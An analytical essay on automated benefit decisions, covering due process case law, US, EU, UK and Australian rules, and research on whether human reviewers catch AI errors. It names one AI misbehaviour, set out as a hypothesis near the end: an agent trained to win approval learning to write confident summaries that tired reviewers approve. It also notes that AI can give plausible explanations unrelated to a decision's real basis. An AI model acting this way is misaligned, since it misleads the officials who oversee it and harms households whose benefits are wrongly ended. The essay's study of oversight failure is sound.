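New York City had been ending residents' aid when a caseworker and a supervisor agreed that a recipient was ineligible. The city sent the recipient a letter with its reasons seven days before payments stopped. Recipients could reply in writing but couldn't appear before the official who made the decision, and they received a full hearing only after the payments had stopped. The Court held that a hearing at that point was too late, because an eligible person might have nothing to live on while waiting.

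The Court required several protections before the city could end someone's aid:

- The recipient must receive timely notice with the reasons for the proposed termination.

- The recipient must be able to present evidence and arguments in person, and to question opposing witnesses.

- An impartial decision maker must rule on the basis of the law and the evidence at the hearing, and explain the result.

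People made all the decisions in *Goldberg*, so the Court did not consider software. Its ruling doesn't prevent an agent from detecting that a household's income has risen or from drafting the notice. But the notice has to give reasons the household can answer. If the agency has counted someone else's wages, a tenant can spot the error in "wages of $1,900 from Lakeside Hotel in March" but not in "income above limit." If the household asks for a hearing, it needs a decision maker who can listen to the explanation and reject the agent's conclusion.

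*Goldberg* doesn't require a hearing before every adverse decision. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Supreme Court allowed the government to stop disability benefits before holding one. The Court weighed the person's interest, the risk of error and the likely value of more safeguards, and the government's interest, including cost. The risk of error is likely to be important for automated systems. If an agency's wage matches are often wrong, it has a weaker case for stopping payments before a hearing.

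German law gives agencies more freedom on procedure. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, an authority that uses automatic equipment may be exempt from the duties to hold a hearing and give reasons. These exemptions date from 1976, when it was harder to explain thousands of printed decisions individually. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer argue that the exemptions should be read narrowly and note that reasons are especially useful where automation makes a decision opaque. Their argument is stronger now that software can easily produce a separate explanation for each household. The explanation still has to give the actual basis for the decision, and an AI model can write a plausible explanation that doesn't.

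Limits on delegation are a separate problem. When a statute gives a power to a particular official, that official generally has to exercise it or pass it to someone the law allows. Courts accept that a minister's staff can act in the minister's name, since no minister could decide every case. It is much less clear that they would accept software on the same basis, because software holds no office and cannot be held accountable. An official with discretion must also be willing to consider the individual case. If she decides every hardship request by a fixed score, she has effectively given up the discretion the legislature gave her.

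A legislature can resolve the delegation problem with a clear statute. Australia's Social Security (Administration) Act 1999 lets the head of the responsible department arrange for computer programs to make decisions, and treats those decisions as the head's own. A household then knows whose decision it can challenge. But the statute doesn't make the software more accurate or able to exercise judgment when a decision requires it.

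### Is an automated letter a decision at all?

The case of Mr. Pintarich, an Australian taxpayer, shows what can happen without such a provision. He owed the Australian Taxation Office a large sum, including interest. In December 2014, an officer entered information into a template, and a computer produced a letter offering him a payout figure of about A$839,000, described as including interest, if he paid by the end of January. He paid on time, but the tax office later told him that he still owed interest and that the letter had been a mistake.

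In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), the Full Court of the Federal Court of Australia ruled two to one against Pintarich. The majority held that a decision requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of that conclusion. The tax office's letter looked like the outward expression, but the officer had never considered whether to cancel the rest of the interest. There was therefore no decision to cancel it, and the letter did not bind the tax office.

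Justice Kerr dissented. He thought the legal meaning of "decision" had to reflect how agencies now work, since people increasingly deal with automated systems and need to be able to rely on official letters. The High Court declined to hear an appeal, so the majority's view stood.

The dissent is more convincing as a matter of fairness, because the tax office chose the template and the taxpayer had no way of knowing what the officer was thinking. The majority's approach allows an agency to save labor by automating its letters and then disown one it regrets. It could also harm people who receive unfavorable letters. If a letter ending a benefit is not a decision, a household may struggle to challenge it under a law that lets courts review decisions. However, the judgment concerned a particular tax power, and a statute that treats a program's output as an official's decision should lead to a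 different result.

German scholars have debated the same problem. One objection was that automated decisions lack the declaration of intent usually considered part of an administrative act. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer report the reply that German law already treats some applications as approved if an authority doesn't respond by a deadline, even if nobody intended to approve them. German law also classifies traffic lights as a form of administrative order. Section 35a removes most of the doubt by expressly recognizing fully automated acts.

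### Renewing and ending the benefit

Whether the law requires a person to decide at the rent-benefit agency depends on the country and the outcome the software would issue. The table covers the case where the agency wants software to issue decisions without a person's approval.

| Kind of rule | Renewing the benefit | Ending the benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Restriction on solely automated decisions | EU: needs an authorizing law. UK: allowed with safeguards, with stricter conditions for data such as disability | The same rules, but households are far more likely to use the safeguards |
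| Permission where there is no discretion | Possible if reliable records settle every condition | Possible only if no hardship clause or disputed fact needs judgment |
| Involvement based on impact | Canada: possible at the lower two levels. EU: effective oversight, without approval of each case | Canada: an official probably has to decide. EU: effective oversight, with more reason to add approval |
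| Tasks reserved for officials | Depends on the wording; SNAP's rule covers renewals too | Reserved under SNAP's rule and under the invented regulation |

Renewal is usually easier to automate because the household gets what it asked for. But a renewal can contain an adverse decision. If the agent renews a benefit but cuts it from $600 to $400 a month, the household loses money it may need for rent. The agency should require the same approval for that reduction as for a termination. A mistaken renewal can also do harm if the agency discovers the overpayment a year later and demands the money back.

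Before an agency ends a benefit because a household's income is too high, someone has to establish that the wages belong to the household and count as income under the program. After that, the agency only has to compare two numbers. If the household disputes the wage record, an official should examine the evidence before the benefit ends.

Ending a benefit because a household hasn't replied can take more judgment than it appears to. Software can easily detect a missed deadline, and Finnish Customs lets it cancel declarations when that happens. But an importer can file again, while a tenant who reapplies may already have fallen behind on the rent. The household may have missed the deadline because the letter went to an old address or someone was in the hospital. If the regulation excuses households with a good reason, an official has to be able to consider that reason.

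A household also has a stronger constitutional claim to a hearing before its benefit stops if the benefit continues until the agency ends it than if it expires after a year. In *Banks v. Block* (1983), a US appeals court held that food-stamp households had no right to continued benefits during an appeal once their certification period had ended. An agency could therefore stop the same payment with fewer safeguards by calling it a failure to renew. A tenant who relies on the payment can't pay the rent in either case, so the agency should give notice and a chance to respond even where the law doesn't require it.

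In a country with an authorizing statute and no rule like SNAP's, the agency could let a script renew the benefit when reliable records show that the household meets every condition and the amount doesn't fall. An official would decide the rest, meaning the about 3,000 terminations a year and any reductions or disputed cases. The statute should also make each automated renewal the agency's own decision, so that a household can rely on the renewal letter.

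## When does a person's review count as a decision?

At the rent-benefit agency, an official approves about 3,000 terminations a year. Suppose she reads each household's file and works out for herself whether its income is over the limit, while a colleague approves the agent's recommendations in a batch every Friday without opening a file. US federal policy and European data protection law can treat their approvals differently, even though the signatures look the same, because both sets of rules consider what the reviewer did.

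### The US federal test

As OMB director, Vought (2025) set the federal test for high-impact AI in memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*. AI is high-impact if its output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on certain interests. These include people's civil rights and privacy, their access to housing, jobs and government services, and their health and safety.

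Vought states that a use of AI can be high-impact whether or not a person oversees the decision, so an approval step does not by itself take a system out of this category. However, his definition of AI excludes systems that only follow rules written by people. The policy therefore covers the agent that interprets an employer's letter but not the script that computes eligibility.

Vought lists 15 categories of use that he presumes to be high-impact. Several involve physical danger, such as controlling traffic or moving heavy robots. Others cover medical care, law enforcement, immigration and federal hiring. The category for public benefits includes deciding whether someone remains eligible for an ongoing benefit, as the rent-benefit renewal does. An agency can overcome the presumption if it finds that the AI's output is not a principal basis for the decision. An official must then document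 the finding for the agency's chief AI officer, who can revisit it at any time, and the agency must publish a summary.

An agency may still use high-impact AI, but it must follow seven minimum practices. Four of them are to test the system before deployment, assess its impact, monitor its performance and let users and the public give feedback. The impact assessment must include the findings of a reviewer who took no part in development, and the person who accepts the risk must sign it. The other three practices bear more directly on human oversight:

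- **Training:** Operators need enough periodic training and assessment to interpret the AI's output, act on it and manage the risks. The training should be specific to the system and the way the agency uses it.

- **Oversight:** The agency must ensure human oversight, intervention and accountability "suitable for high-impact use cases". Where practicable, the system also needs a fail-safe that minimizes the risk of significant harm.

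- **Appeals:** People affected by a decision must have access to a timely human review and a chance to appeal, "when appropriate". An agency can adapt an appeals process it already has.

None of these practices requires an official to approve each action. Vought gives the example of a safety mechanism that has to act immediately, so waiting for approval would be impractical. A human on the loop could therefore satisfy the oversight requirement for some systems. Words like "suitable" and "when appropriate" are also open to interpretation, so two agencies could comply with very different levels of staffing.

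Pilots are exempt from the minimum practices if they are limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer certifies them. The agency must still apply the practices where practicable and let people opt out where possible. The chief AI officer can also waive a practice for a particular system, but only after finding in writing that following it would increase overall risk or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The officer can't delegate this power and must recertify each waiver every year.

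Agencies had until April 3, 2026 to document the minimum practices and must safely discontinue any high-impact use that does not comply. FedScoop reported that the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) posted an inventory reflecting its practices months after that deadline.

### How an official's review changes the classification

Vought does not explain how much a person has to do before the AI stops being a principal basis. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets federal hiring policy, gave its answer on August 27, 2026. Its director, Kupor (2026), in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*, urges agencies to use AI throughout hiring and describes what an official has to do with the output:

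1. She independently reviews the supporting data. For a résumé screening, this means the whole application and not only the AI's summary of it.

2. She evaluates the logic of the decision by comparing the evidence with the job's requirements.

3. She adopts the result as her own determination and justifies it from the record.

Kupor considers the AI's output generally not a principal basis if she does all three, because her own work supplies the justification. He calls the inquiry "functional, not formal". A simple way to apply it is to check whether the file would still contain a reason for the decision if the AI's output were deleted.

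In two hypothetical screenings for a job that requires one year of experience auditing contracts, an applicant lists five previous jobs that include a total of eight months of auditing work. In both screenings, the agent recommends rejecting her and the official agrees.

| | First screening | Second screening |
|---|---|---|
| What the official opens | The agent's recommendation | The résumé, its attachments and the job's requirements |
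| What she checks | That the form is complete | Whether the duties in any of the five jobs count as auditing, and for how long |
| Reason she records | The agent's sentence, "lacks one year of experience" | The dates and duties of the relevant jobs, and why they total eight months |
| Outcome | Rejected and signed | Rejected and signed |
| Classification on Kupor's test | High-impact | Generally not high-impact |

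Both officials reach the correct result, but the first would have signed just as readily if the agent had misread the dates and the applicant had 18 months of experience. Kupor says that if officials in practice approve outputs without independently reviewing the record, the agency must treat the use as high-impact, even if its procedures include a review step. He calls for particular care with adverse recommendations, and a recorded reason that only restates the AI's is not enough.

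The classification covers a use of AI, not a single application. If nine of an agency's ten screeners work like the first official, the tenth's diligence doesn't change the classification. The agency therefore has to know what its staff usually do. Under Kupor's model form, the agency commits to revisiting the classification if an audit shows that the review isn't working as documented.

Kupor's test is harder to apply to scores. An official may certify an AI-generated score if she can trace it to the agency's scoring plan and the applicant's answers. Kupor lets her review how the score was derived "in summary form", which fits poorly with his demand that she consider the whole application. If the AI also writes the summary, she may be checking one AI output against another. He is firmer about scores that nobody can trace, which are likely to be a principal basis for the decision even if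 an official certifies them.

Kupor also considers cases where the AI flags nothing. An agent might check a candidate's file for missing documents before a final job offer. An official must verify any flag that would remove the candidate, and she can't let the absence of a flag replace a certification she has to make herself. Likewise, an official in the rent-benefit office who opens only the files the agent has flagged isn't reviewing the others.

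The hiring memorandum is advice. Kupor developed it in consultation with OMB, but each agency makes its own determinations, and Vought's memorandum prevails if the two conflict. OPM wrote the hiring memorandum for hiring only, but an agency could reasonably apply its reasoning to benefits.

### The European test

In European law, a related question determines whether Article 22 of the GDPR applies. The leading case is *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union's ruling on the credit-scoring company SCHUFA. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. When she asked about her data, SCHUFA told her the score but withheld the details of the calculation as a trade secret. It also said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

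The Court did not accept that division of roles. According to the German court that referred the case, banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the applicant's score was too low. The Court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, nobody would have to explain the score to the applicant, because SCHUFA could reply that it had decided nothing and the bank generally wouldn't know how the score was calculated.

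Suppose a contractor gives the rent-benefit agency a fraud score for each household, and officials almost always suspend payment when the score is high. After SCHUFA, the agency can't assume that an official's signature keeps the score outside Article 22. The law is less clear if one agency both runs the software and employs the reviewer. The Court's reasoning relied partly on the involvement of three separate parties, whereas a single agency could explain both the score and the decision. But the Court's concern about a score that almost entirely determines the outcome still applies.

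In the same ruling, the Court of Justice of the European Union relied on the GDPR's preamble to hold that national laws authorizing automated decisions must include safeguards, at least the right to obtain human intervention, to comment and to challenge the decision. A law that lets an agency end benefits automatically must therefore give each household access to a human reviewer on request.

In a 2019 post, the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), summarized what reviewers should do under its own guidance and that of the European Data Protection Board, the EU's joint body of regulators. Reviewers should not routinely apply the system's recommendation. They must weigh and interpret it, and they need the authority and competence to go against it. According to the Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019),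 the ICO warned that decisions may effectively count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with the system and can't demonstrate that they genuinely assessed its output. Reviewers also need to be confident that nobody will penalize them for overriding the system.

The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, which concerns recruitment, applies the UK's new definition of a solely automated decision by testing whether a person can have real influence over the decision before it is applied, with the authority, discretion and competence to change it. The ICO's general guidance, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), came out as a consultation draft on March 31, so agencies should check for a final version.

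An official on the loop who restores a benefit after the agent has ended it may prevent harm to the household, but she had no part in the original decision. In the UK, that decision would probably count as solely automated, and the agency would owe the household the safeguards that apply to such decisions.

Kupor's test focuses on the reasons in the file, while the ICO puts more weight on the reviewer's power to change the outcome. An official who reads everything would still fail the ICO's test if her manager forbade her to overrule the agent. The American memoranda create no rights for the public, so a rejected applicant can't sue an agency just for misclassifying its software, whereas people in the EU and the UK have rights under data protection law.

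### The dispute over classification

Critics say agencies avoid safeguards by pointing out that a person formally makes the decision. The FedScoop article *Fewer than 1% of HHS's AI uses are 'high impact'* found that the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) had classified only two of its nearly 450 AI uses as high impact in its 2025 inventory. The share was 23 percent at the Department of Homeland Security, 36 percent at the Justice Department and 59 percent at the Department of Veterans Affairs.

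These shares don't prove that HHS misclassified anything, as FedScoop acknowledges. NASA reported only one high-impact use out of 425, which is plausible for an agency that decides few people's benefits. HHS's work is different, and some of its entries are hard to explain. One planned system would use generative AI to make "the first cut at scoring" scholarship essays, but HHS did not list it as even presumed high-impact. Another system extracts information about parents from notices about children separated from them at the border. HHS labeled it safety-impacting a year earlier but now says it is "narrowly focused" on extracting data and is not a principal basis for decisions.

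DHS used similar reasoning for ELITE, a tool made by the data company Palantir. The department said the tool's output was limited to standardized address data, according to FedScoop, and a former OMB adviser on AI called the classification "jarring to see".

Under Kupor's functional test, how officials use a tool's output matters even if the tool only extracts data. If they go back to the scanned notices, the extraction just saves them time, but if they work only from the extracted fields, an omission by the software can determine what happens next. The inventory entries give too little detail to tell which they do. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, complained that HHS's justifications were only two sentences long.

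Critics can also object that Vought's phrase is "a principal basis", not "the principal basis". An analysis in Just Security argued, about an earlier policy with the same phrase, that the AI output need only be an important factor, not the predominant one. On this reading, a decision can have two principal bases, so an official's careful review would supply one without necessarily removing the AI output as the other. Kupor's approach makes more sense if the test is what justifies the decision, but the critics have a point if the test is what influenced the outcome.

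OPM replies that many agencies have been too cautious. In *Hey Siri, Hire a Federal Employee*, Starr, OPM's chief information officer, argues that the résumé and the job's requirements determine whether an applicant is qualified, and that AI can support the decision by highlighting relevant lines without becoming its basis, provided the official considers the whole application. Anex-Ries told FedScoop (*OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring*, 2026) that the guidance was generally a positive step, but that summaries and recommendations would strongly influence who gets hired and could still fall outside the minimum practices.

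Documented independent review addresses the concern that officials rubber-stamp an agent's recommendations, because it gives auditors something to check. It is less effective against the concern that the agent influences officials' judgment. The agent chooses which résumé lines to highlight, and an official may read the rest less closely as a result, even if she records her own reasons. Auditors can't tell from a signed file how often this happens, but researchers can measure it in experiments with reviewers.

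Organizations' own accounts of their checking need similar caution. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026) cites research in which 84 percent of organizations using AI said they checked its outputs and 67 percent reported significant checking. But when the ICO reviewed recruitment by more than 30 employers, it found that they often relied on automated tools without effective human oversight, according to A&O Shearman's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations on the use of automated decision-making*. Both findings can be accurate, since they cover different groups. Still, an agency that wants an exemption because its officials review every case should have stronger evidence than the officials' own statements.

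Once an agency decides that a use isn't high-impact, it no longer has to do the testing and monitoring that Vought requires, even though these could reveal that the review has become a formality. Kupor partly fills this gap for résumé screening by asking agencies to establish the AI's accuracy through sampling. Agencies should also sample the reviews, for example by having a second official decide some cases without seeing the agent's recommendation.

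### What independent review costs

Neither Kupor nor Starr estimates how long an independent review takes. Starr reports that the government takes 87 days on average to hire someone, against a target of 80, but most of that time could be spent waiting. An agent might shorten the wait without saving officials much work.

The time an agent saves depends partly on how much the reviewer still reads. In a hypothetical case, a screener without AI needs 15 minutes for each of 400 applications, or 100 hours in total. If an agent finds the relevant passages and drafts a reason, but she still reads each application in full, she needs nine minutes for each, or 60 hours. If she simply approves each recommendation in 20 seconds, she finishes in a little over two hours.

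Independent review still saves 40 hours, but an agency would have to give it up to save 98. The agency's time records can show whether its reviews are independent, because no official can read a résumé, its attachments and the job's requirements in 20 seconds, even if the file records a review.

Independent review is easier to justify when the agency reserves it for decisions that need it. Reviewing the rent-benefit agency's 3,000 terminations independently, at 30 minutes each, would take 1,500 hours a year, less than one full-time job. Reviewing all 50,000 cases that way would take 25,000 hours, which would require more than a dozen officials.

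For the 47,000 households whose benefits continue, a US agency could instead accept that its agent is high-impact. It would then have to test and monitor the agent, train the staff who operate it, and offer human review to households that object, for instance because the agent reduced their payment. Much of this work doesn't increase with the number of cases. Unless another law requires an official to decide, this approach is more honest than having her sign 47,000 renewals she hasn't read, and it probably protects households better.

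## Do people who approve each case catch the errors?

An official at the rent-benefit agency now reviews about 3,000 proposed terminations a year. Her review may satisfy the law, but it protects households only if she catches the terminations the agent got wrong. Research on similar work suggests she will miss many of them, and how many she catches depends heavily on how the agency designs her task.

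In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 documents on how people should oversee government algorithms, including laws, official guidance and software manuals. He compared them with research on how people use automated advice, and concluded that people can't reliably provide the oversight the policies require. He ran no new experiment, and many of the studies he reviewed concern courts, police or simulated decisions, so we can't tell from them how often a benefits official would miss an error.

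### Four ways approval can fail

Suppose the agent recommends ending a household's benefit because of a wage record that belongs to a namesake. The official might approve the mistake for any of four reasons:

- Automation bias: she accepts the match because the software proposed it, even though the dates of birth on her screen differ. Researchers call this a commission error. In an omission error, she overlooks a problem because the software didn't alert her to it.

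- Selective adherence: she accepts recommendations that fit what she already believes and questions the others. If she thinks hotel workers often hide income, she may approve a match with a hotel's payroll but double-check one with a school's.

- Approval fatigue: this is the 60th match she has seen today, the first 59 were correct, and she has stopped reading closely.

- Lack of time, information or authority: she suspects an error but has only two minutes for the case, can't open the wage record, or expects trouble from her manager if she rejects it.

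Each problem needs a different solution. A break may help a tired official, but it won't change her beliefs about hotel workers. Training is little use to someone who can't open the wage record. Reviewers may also have formal authority that they can't use in practice. Dan Leiva, who advises executives on AI, argues in TechTarget's *Human-in-the-loop shouldn't rubber-stamp decisions* that reviewers must be able to stop a decision without penalty, because otherwise nobody will stop one. This is one consultant's opinion, but the UK's data protection regulator also demands that reviewers be free to override the system.

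### Do officials trust algorithms too much?

People who approve each case do not always catch the errors. Green cites a study of live facial recognition in London in which police judged the computer's matches correct three times as often as they were. The officers' job was to check the system, and nobody had ordered them to follow it.

Many American courts give judges a score that estimates the risk of releasing a defendant before trial. According to the studies Green cites, judges frequently override the algorithm by detaining people it recommends releasing. They also often treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. An override isn't automatically a mistake, because judges have to consider matters that the score leaves out. But the racial gap suggests that human discretion can add bias to a decision as well as remove it.

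Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) tested whether people trust algorithms more than they trust other people. They gave participants in the Netherlands a prediction about a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence. They told some participants that the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. Participants did not follow the algorithm more than the expert, so the researchers concluded that there was no evidence of automation bias. However, the test would not detect bias in people who trust algorithms and experts equally, but trust both too much.

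In a second experiment, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. Whether the advice came from an algorithm or a person again made no significant difference. The two experiments had about 1,500 participants in total.

The researchers then repeated the design with more than 1,300 civil servants. They again found no special trust in algorithms, but no selective adherence either. They ran this experiment shortly after a scandal in which Dutch authorities wrongly accused families of childcare benefit fraud, and they suggested that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. The evidence for selective adherence is therefore weaker for officials than for the public.

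In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether human overseers prevent discrimination. They first recruited 528 members of the public as "applicants", who added up numbers against the clock and decided how much of a sum of money to return to a lender. They used the results to train AI models to predict who would perform well.

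In the summer of 2023, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany chose between applicants in 12 pairs. Their pay depended on how well a chosen applicant had performed. The researchers divided them into three groups of similar size. One had no AI, one received advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and one received advice from a "generic" AI that used both and favored men and Germans. The researchers warned the last group that relying on the AI could lead them to discriminate.

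The professionals were as likely to follow the generic AI as the fair one, but they didn't follow either very closely. Even when the AI rated one applicant clearly higher, they chose that applicant only about 55 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected from choosing at random. Most would have earned more by always following the AI's advice.

Even this weak influence affected whom the professionals chose. Without AI, they favored women. With the fair AI this preference disappeared, and with the generic AI they favored men. The Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

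Gaudeul and colleagues describe the professionals' behavior as algorithm aversion, a tendency to reject a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. They report that the professionals sometimes overrode the fair AI to suit their own preferences, but those preferences affected their choices about equally with and without AI, so the AI doesn't seem to have amplified them. The participants were not officials, and someone choosing between strangers in an online experiment may behave differently from someone who can end a family's benefit.

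These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the studies measured different things and a reviewer who ignores plenty of good advice can still accept bad advice. The London study compared officers' confidence with the system's accuracy, the Dutch researchers compared trust in an algorithm with trust in an expert, and the Joint Research Centre measured how much advice changed people's choices.

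The rent-benefit agency needs its official to reject wrong recommendations at a higher rate than correct ones. Suppose 150 of the 3,000 proposed terminations are wrong. An official who cannot tell which are wrong, and rejects one in ten, would reject 300, which might look conscientious to an auditor. But she would catch only about 15 of the errors and block about 285 correct terminations. European regulators have good reason to be suspicious of reviewers who routinely agree with a system, but an agency that set a target for rejections could get the same results as this official.

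Reviewers can sometimes catch errors. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, uses an algorithm to help staff decide which reports of child neglect to investigate, and Green cites an evaluation in which staff overrode many of its errors. One plausible reason is that staff could compare the algorithm's score with what they knew about the family. An official who sees only the agent's account of a case has less to compare it with.

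### Repeated requests and rare errors

AI agents can ask for approval many times during one task. Mitchell and colleagues warn that users who keep approving these requests stop paying close attention. The clearest measurements come from software development, where agents ask programmers for permission to run commands on their computers.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to work with its coding agent (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). During each session, the company changed the text of one permission request to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. Testers refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

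The figures need some caution because Anthropic published them to justify replacing most of these requests with its own automated check. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to care about damage. Those who reached 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest, in which case fatigue explains only part of the decline. Even so, a 13.6 percent success rate would be hard to defend for decisions about people's rent.

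Anthropic also reports that ordinary users of the coding agent approve 97 percent of its permission requests but reject 39 percent of its plans. People may read plans more carefully, or the plans may be worse. If people do read plans more carefully, that is another reason for the rent-benefit official to approve a whole termination once instead of each step separately.

Errors may also be hard to find because they are rare. Psychologists have found that people searching images, such as X-rays of luggage, miss a larger share of targets when targets seldom appear. A tester who sees one dangerous command in a long session faces a similar task. But Anthropic's test didn't compare rare dangers with common ones, so it can't show how much of the failure came from rarity. Reading a benefit file also differs from scanning an image, so the psychologists' finding may not apply to it.

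If the effect does apply to case files, a more accurate agent would lead its reviewer to catch a smaller share of the errors. Suppose the agency improves its agent so that only 30 of the 3,000 proposed terminations are wrong instead of 150, and the share of errors the official catches falls from 60 percent to 30 percent because she so rarely finds one. The number of errors she misses still falls, from 60 to 21, so improving the agent is worthwhile. But the agency shouldn't assume that she will keep catching the same share.

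Mitchell and colleagues argue that overseeing AI agents erodes the skills that oversight requires. They cite research on lost skills and weaker critical thinking among people who use automation, including early evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with AI. Writing an essay with AI is different from supervising an agent, however. It is reasonable to infer that supervision also damages people's judgment, but none of the research they describe measured this directly.

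They also describe a possible feedback loop. If developers train an agent to win approval, and its reviewers are tired, the agent may learn to write confident summaries that are easy to approve. This is also a hypothesis, but it gives the rent-benefit agency a good reason not to treat its official's approvals as proof that the agent was right.

### Does careful review cancel the savings?

Agencies usually introduce agents to save work, but careful review adds some of it back. In *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, Relins and Birks (2026) argue that promising both large savings and meaningful review is incoherent for many tasks. Their preprint concerns British policing and has not yet been peer reviewed. They reason from the nature of the technology and did not measure how well reviewers perform.

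Relins and Birks accept that people can oversee a narrow tool, such as one that produces a risk score. The reviewer considers the score together with information the tool didn't have. General-purpose AI is built on large language models and can attempt almost any task that someone describes in words. It often writes the very analysis that the reviewer would otherwise have written. Their argument then has three steps:

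1. The AI does the reviewer's own analytical work, so the two no longer contribute different things.

2. To find an error in the analysis, the reviewer must already know the correct one or work it out independently.

3. If she can do that, she didn't need the AI. If she can't, she has to repeat its work in order to check it.

The first step is true of a long summary or a narrative assessment, but less so of many things an agent does in a benefits office. The conclusion that a tenant earned $1,900 at Lakeside Hotel in March is specific enough for the official to compare with what she knows from elsewhere, for example that the hotel closed in February. Relins and Birks apply their argument to many tasks, but not all.

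The second step is more doubtful, because checking an answer can take much less work than finding it. The agent may have searched 40 pages and several databases to find the wage record. If it cites the record, the official can open it and compare the name, date of birth and address with the household's, without repeating the search.

The official also doesn't have to know how the model reached its conclusion. Relins and Birks cite research showing that a model's account of its reasoning often doesn't reflect what produced the output, which is a serious problem if the official relies on that account. But she can check whether the date of birth on the wage record matches the household's without knowing why the model chose that record.

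But citations don't show what the agent left out. Suppose the file also contains a letter showing that the hotel corrected its payroll in April. If the agent ignored the letter, the official will find that every cited record is genuine, but the conclusion will still be wrong. Relins and Birks similarly point out that AI-written text can mislead by omission even if every statement is true. The official has to look through the file herself to find the letter, so the second step of their argument is much stronger for omissions.

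The third step overstates the problem even when the official reads everything. The screener in the earlier hiring example read each application in full and still saved 6 minutes out of 15, because the agent had found the relevant passages and drafted a reason. An agency might also want both an agent and an official to examine each termination, even if this saves no time, because two independent readings catch more errors.

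To see what the agency would gain and lose, suppose 100 of the 150 wrong terminations were based on someone else's wage record and the other 50 happened because the agent overlooked a document. The table assumes the official judges everything she reads correctly, so it shows the most she could achieve.

| What the official opens | Time per case | Hours for 3,000 cases | Wrong wage records caught | Overlooked documents caught |
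|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the recommendation | 20 seconds | 17 | 0 of 100 | 0 of 50 |
| The records the agent cites | 6 minutes | 300 | 100 of 100 | 0 of 50 |
| The whole file | 30 minutes | 1,500 | 100 of 100 | 50 of 50 |

Checking only the cited records saves 1,200 hours but leaves 50 households to lose their benefit wrongly. Relins and Birks are therefore right that the largest savings require the agency to give up some protection. But if they mean that useful review can never take less time than doing the work, they are wrong. The agency could reduce this loss of protection with a script that lists every document the agent didn't cite, so that the official can open the ones that look relevant.

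A review of more than 100 studies by Vaccaro and colleagues, cited in *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026), found that people and AI together performed significantly worse on average than whichever of the two was better alone. Combining them tended to reduce performance in decision tasks and improve it in tasks that involved creating something. Adding a person made the results worse where the AI was better than people, but the combination helped where it wasn't.

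The review compared joint decisions with those of the person or the AI alone, whichever was better, but agencies don't always have that choice. According to In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI*, joint decisions may be slightly better than people's decisions alone, even in tasks where AI exceeds human expertise. An accurate agent may therefore still help an official who is legally required to decide, but where the law allows software to decide alone, adding an approver could lower accuracy. An agency might still want an approver to listen to households and take responsibility for outcomes, which the review didn't measure.

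Wilson and colleagues argue, without new measurements, that companies and commentators use "human in the loop" to make a system sound safe, much as "greenwashing" makes a product sound environmentally friendly. They want readers to ask what effect the person has and what evidence there is for it, which is good advice for anyone buying an agent. They also claim that decision systems contain no real loop, but this is less convincing for AI agents, such as one that keeps writing to a household until it has the right payslip.

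### What helps officials catch more errors?

Several popular remedies have done poorly in tests. Green cites studies in which explanations didn't help people use an algorithm's predictions better. Some explanations made people trust the algorithm's recommendations more, even when the recommendations were wrong or the explanation had nothing to do with how the algorithm worked. In another study, showing people how a model worked made them worse at detecting its errors. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* describes an experiment by its authors in which people who received an explanation of an algorithm still didn't learn to disregard its poor advice.

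Training and warnings have limits as well. Green reports that automation bias persisted after training and after explicit instructions to verify the system. In the Joint Research Centre study, professionals who were warned that the generic AI could lead them to discriminate followed it as much as others followed the fair AI. No group used the generic AI without the warning, so the warning may have helped a little, but it didn't solve the problem.

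Changing the AI worked better in that experiment for reducing gender bias, but it didn't reduce bias about nationality. When Gaudeul and colleagues removed gender and nationality from the models, accuracy fell from about 92 to 85 percent in the banking task and from about 91 to 85 percent in the hiring task.

Another remedy is to have officials judge the case before they see the agent's answer. Mitchell and colleagues recommend this because people tend to agree with a recommendation they see before forming their own view. They give no figures for how many more errors this would catch, and they note early evidence that users may dislike designs that reduce over-reliance. Judging first also gives up much of the time an agent saves. The agency could keep more of that time by having officials judge first only at the step most likely to go wrong. For example, the official could decide whether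 the wage record and the household's details belong to the same person before seeing the agent's answer.

Citing sources should help officials catch errors that they can see in a record, but this claim is based more on reasoning than on tests with officials. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which users of generative AI took the mere presence of citations as a sign of accuracy. If officials do the same, citations could make them less careful. An agency that relies on citations should at least record whether its officials open them.

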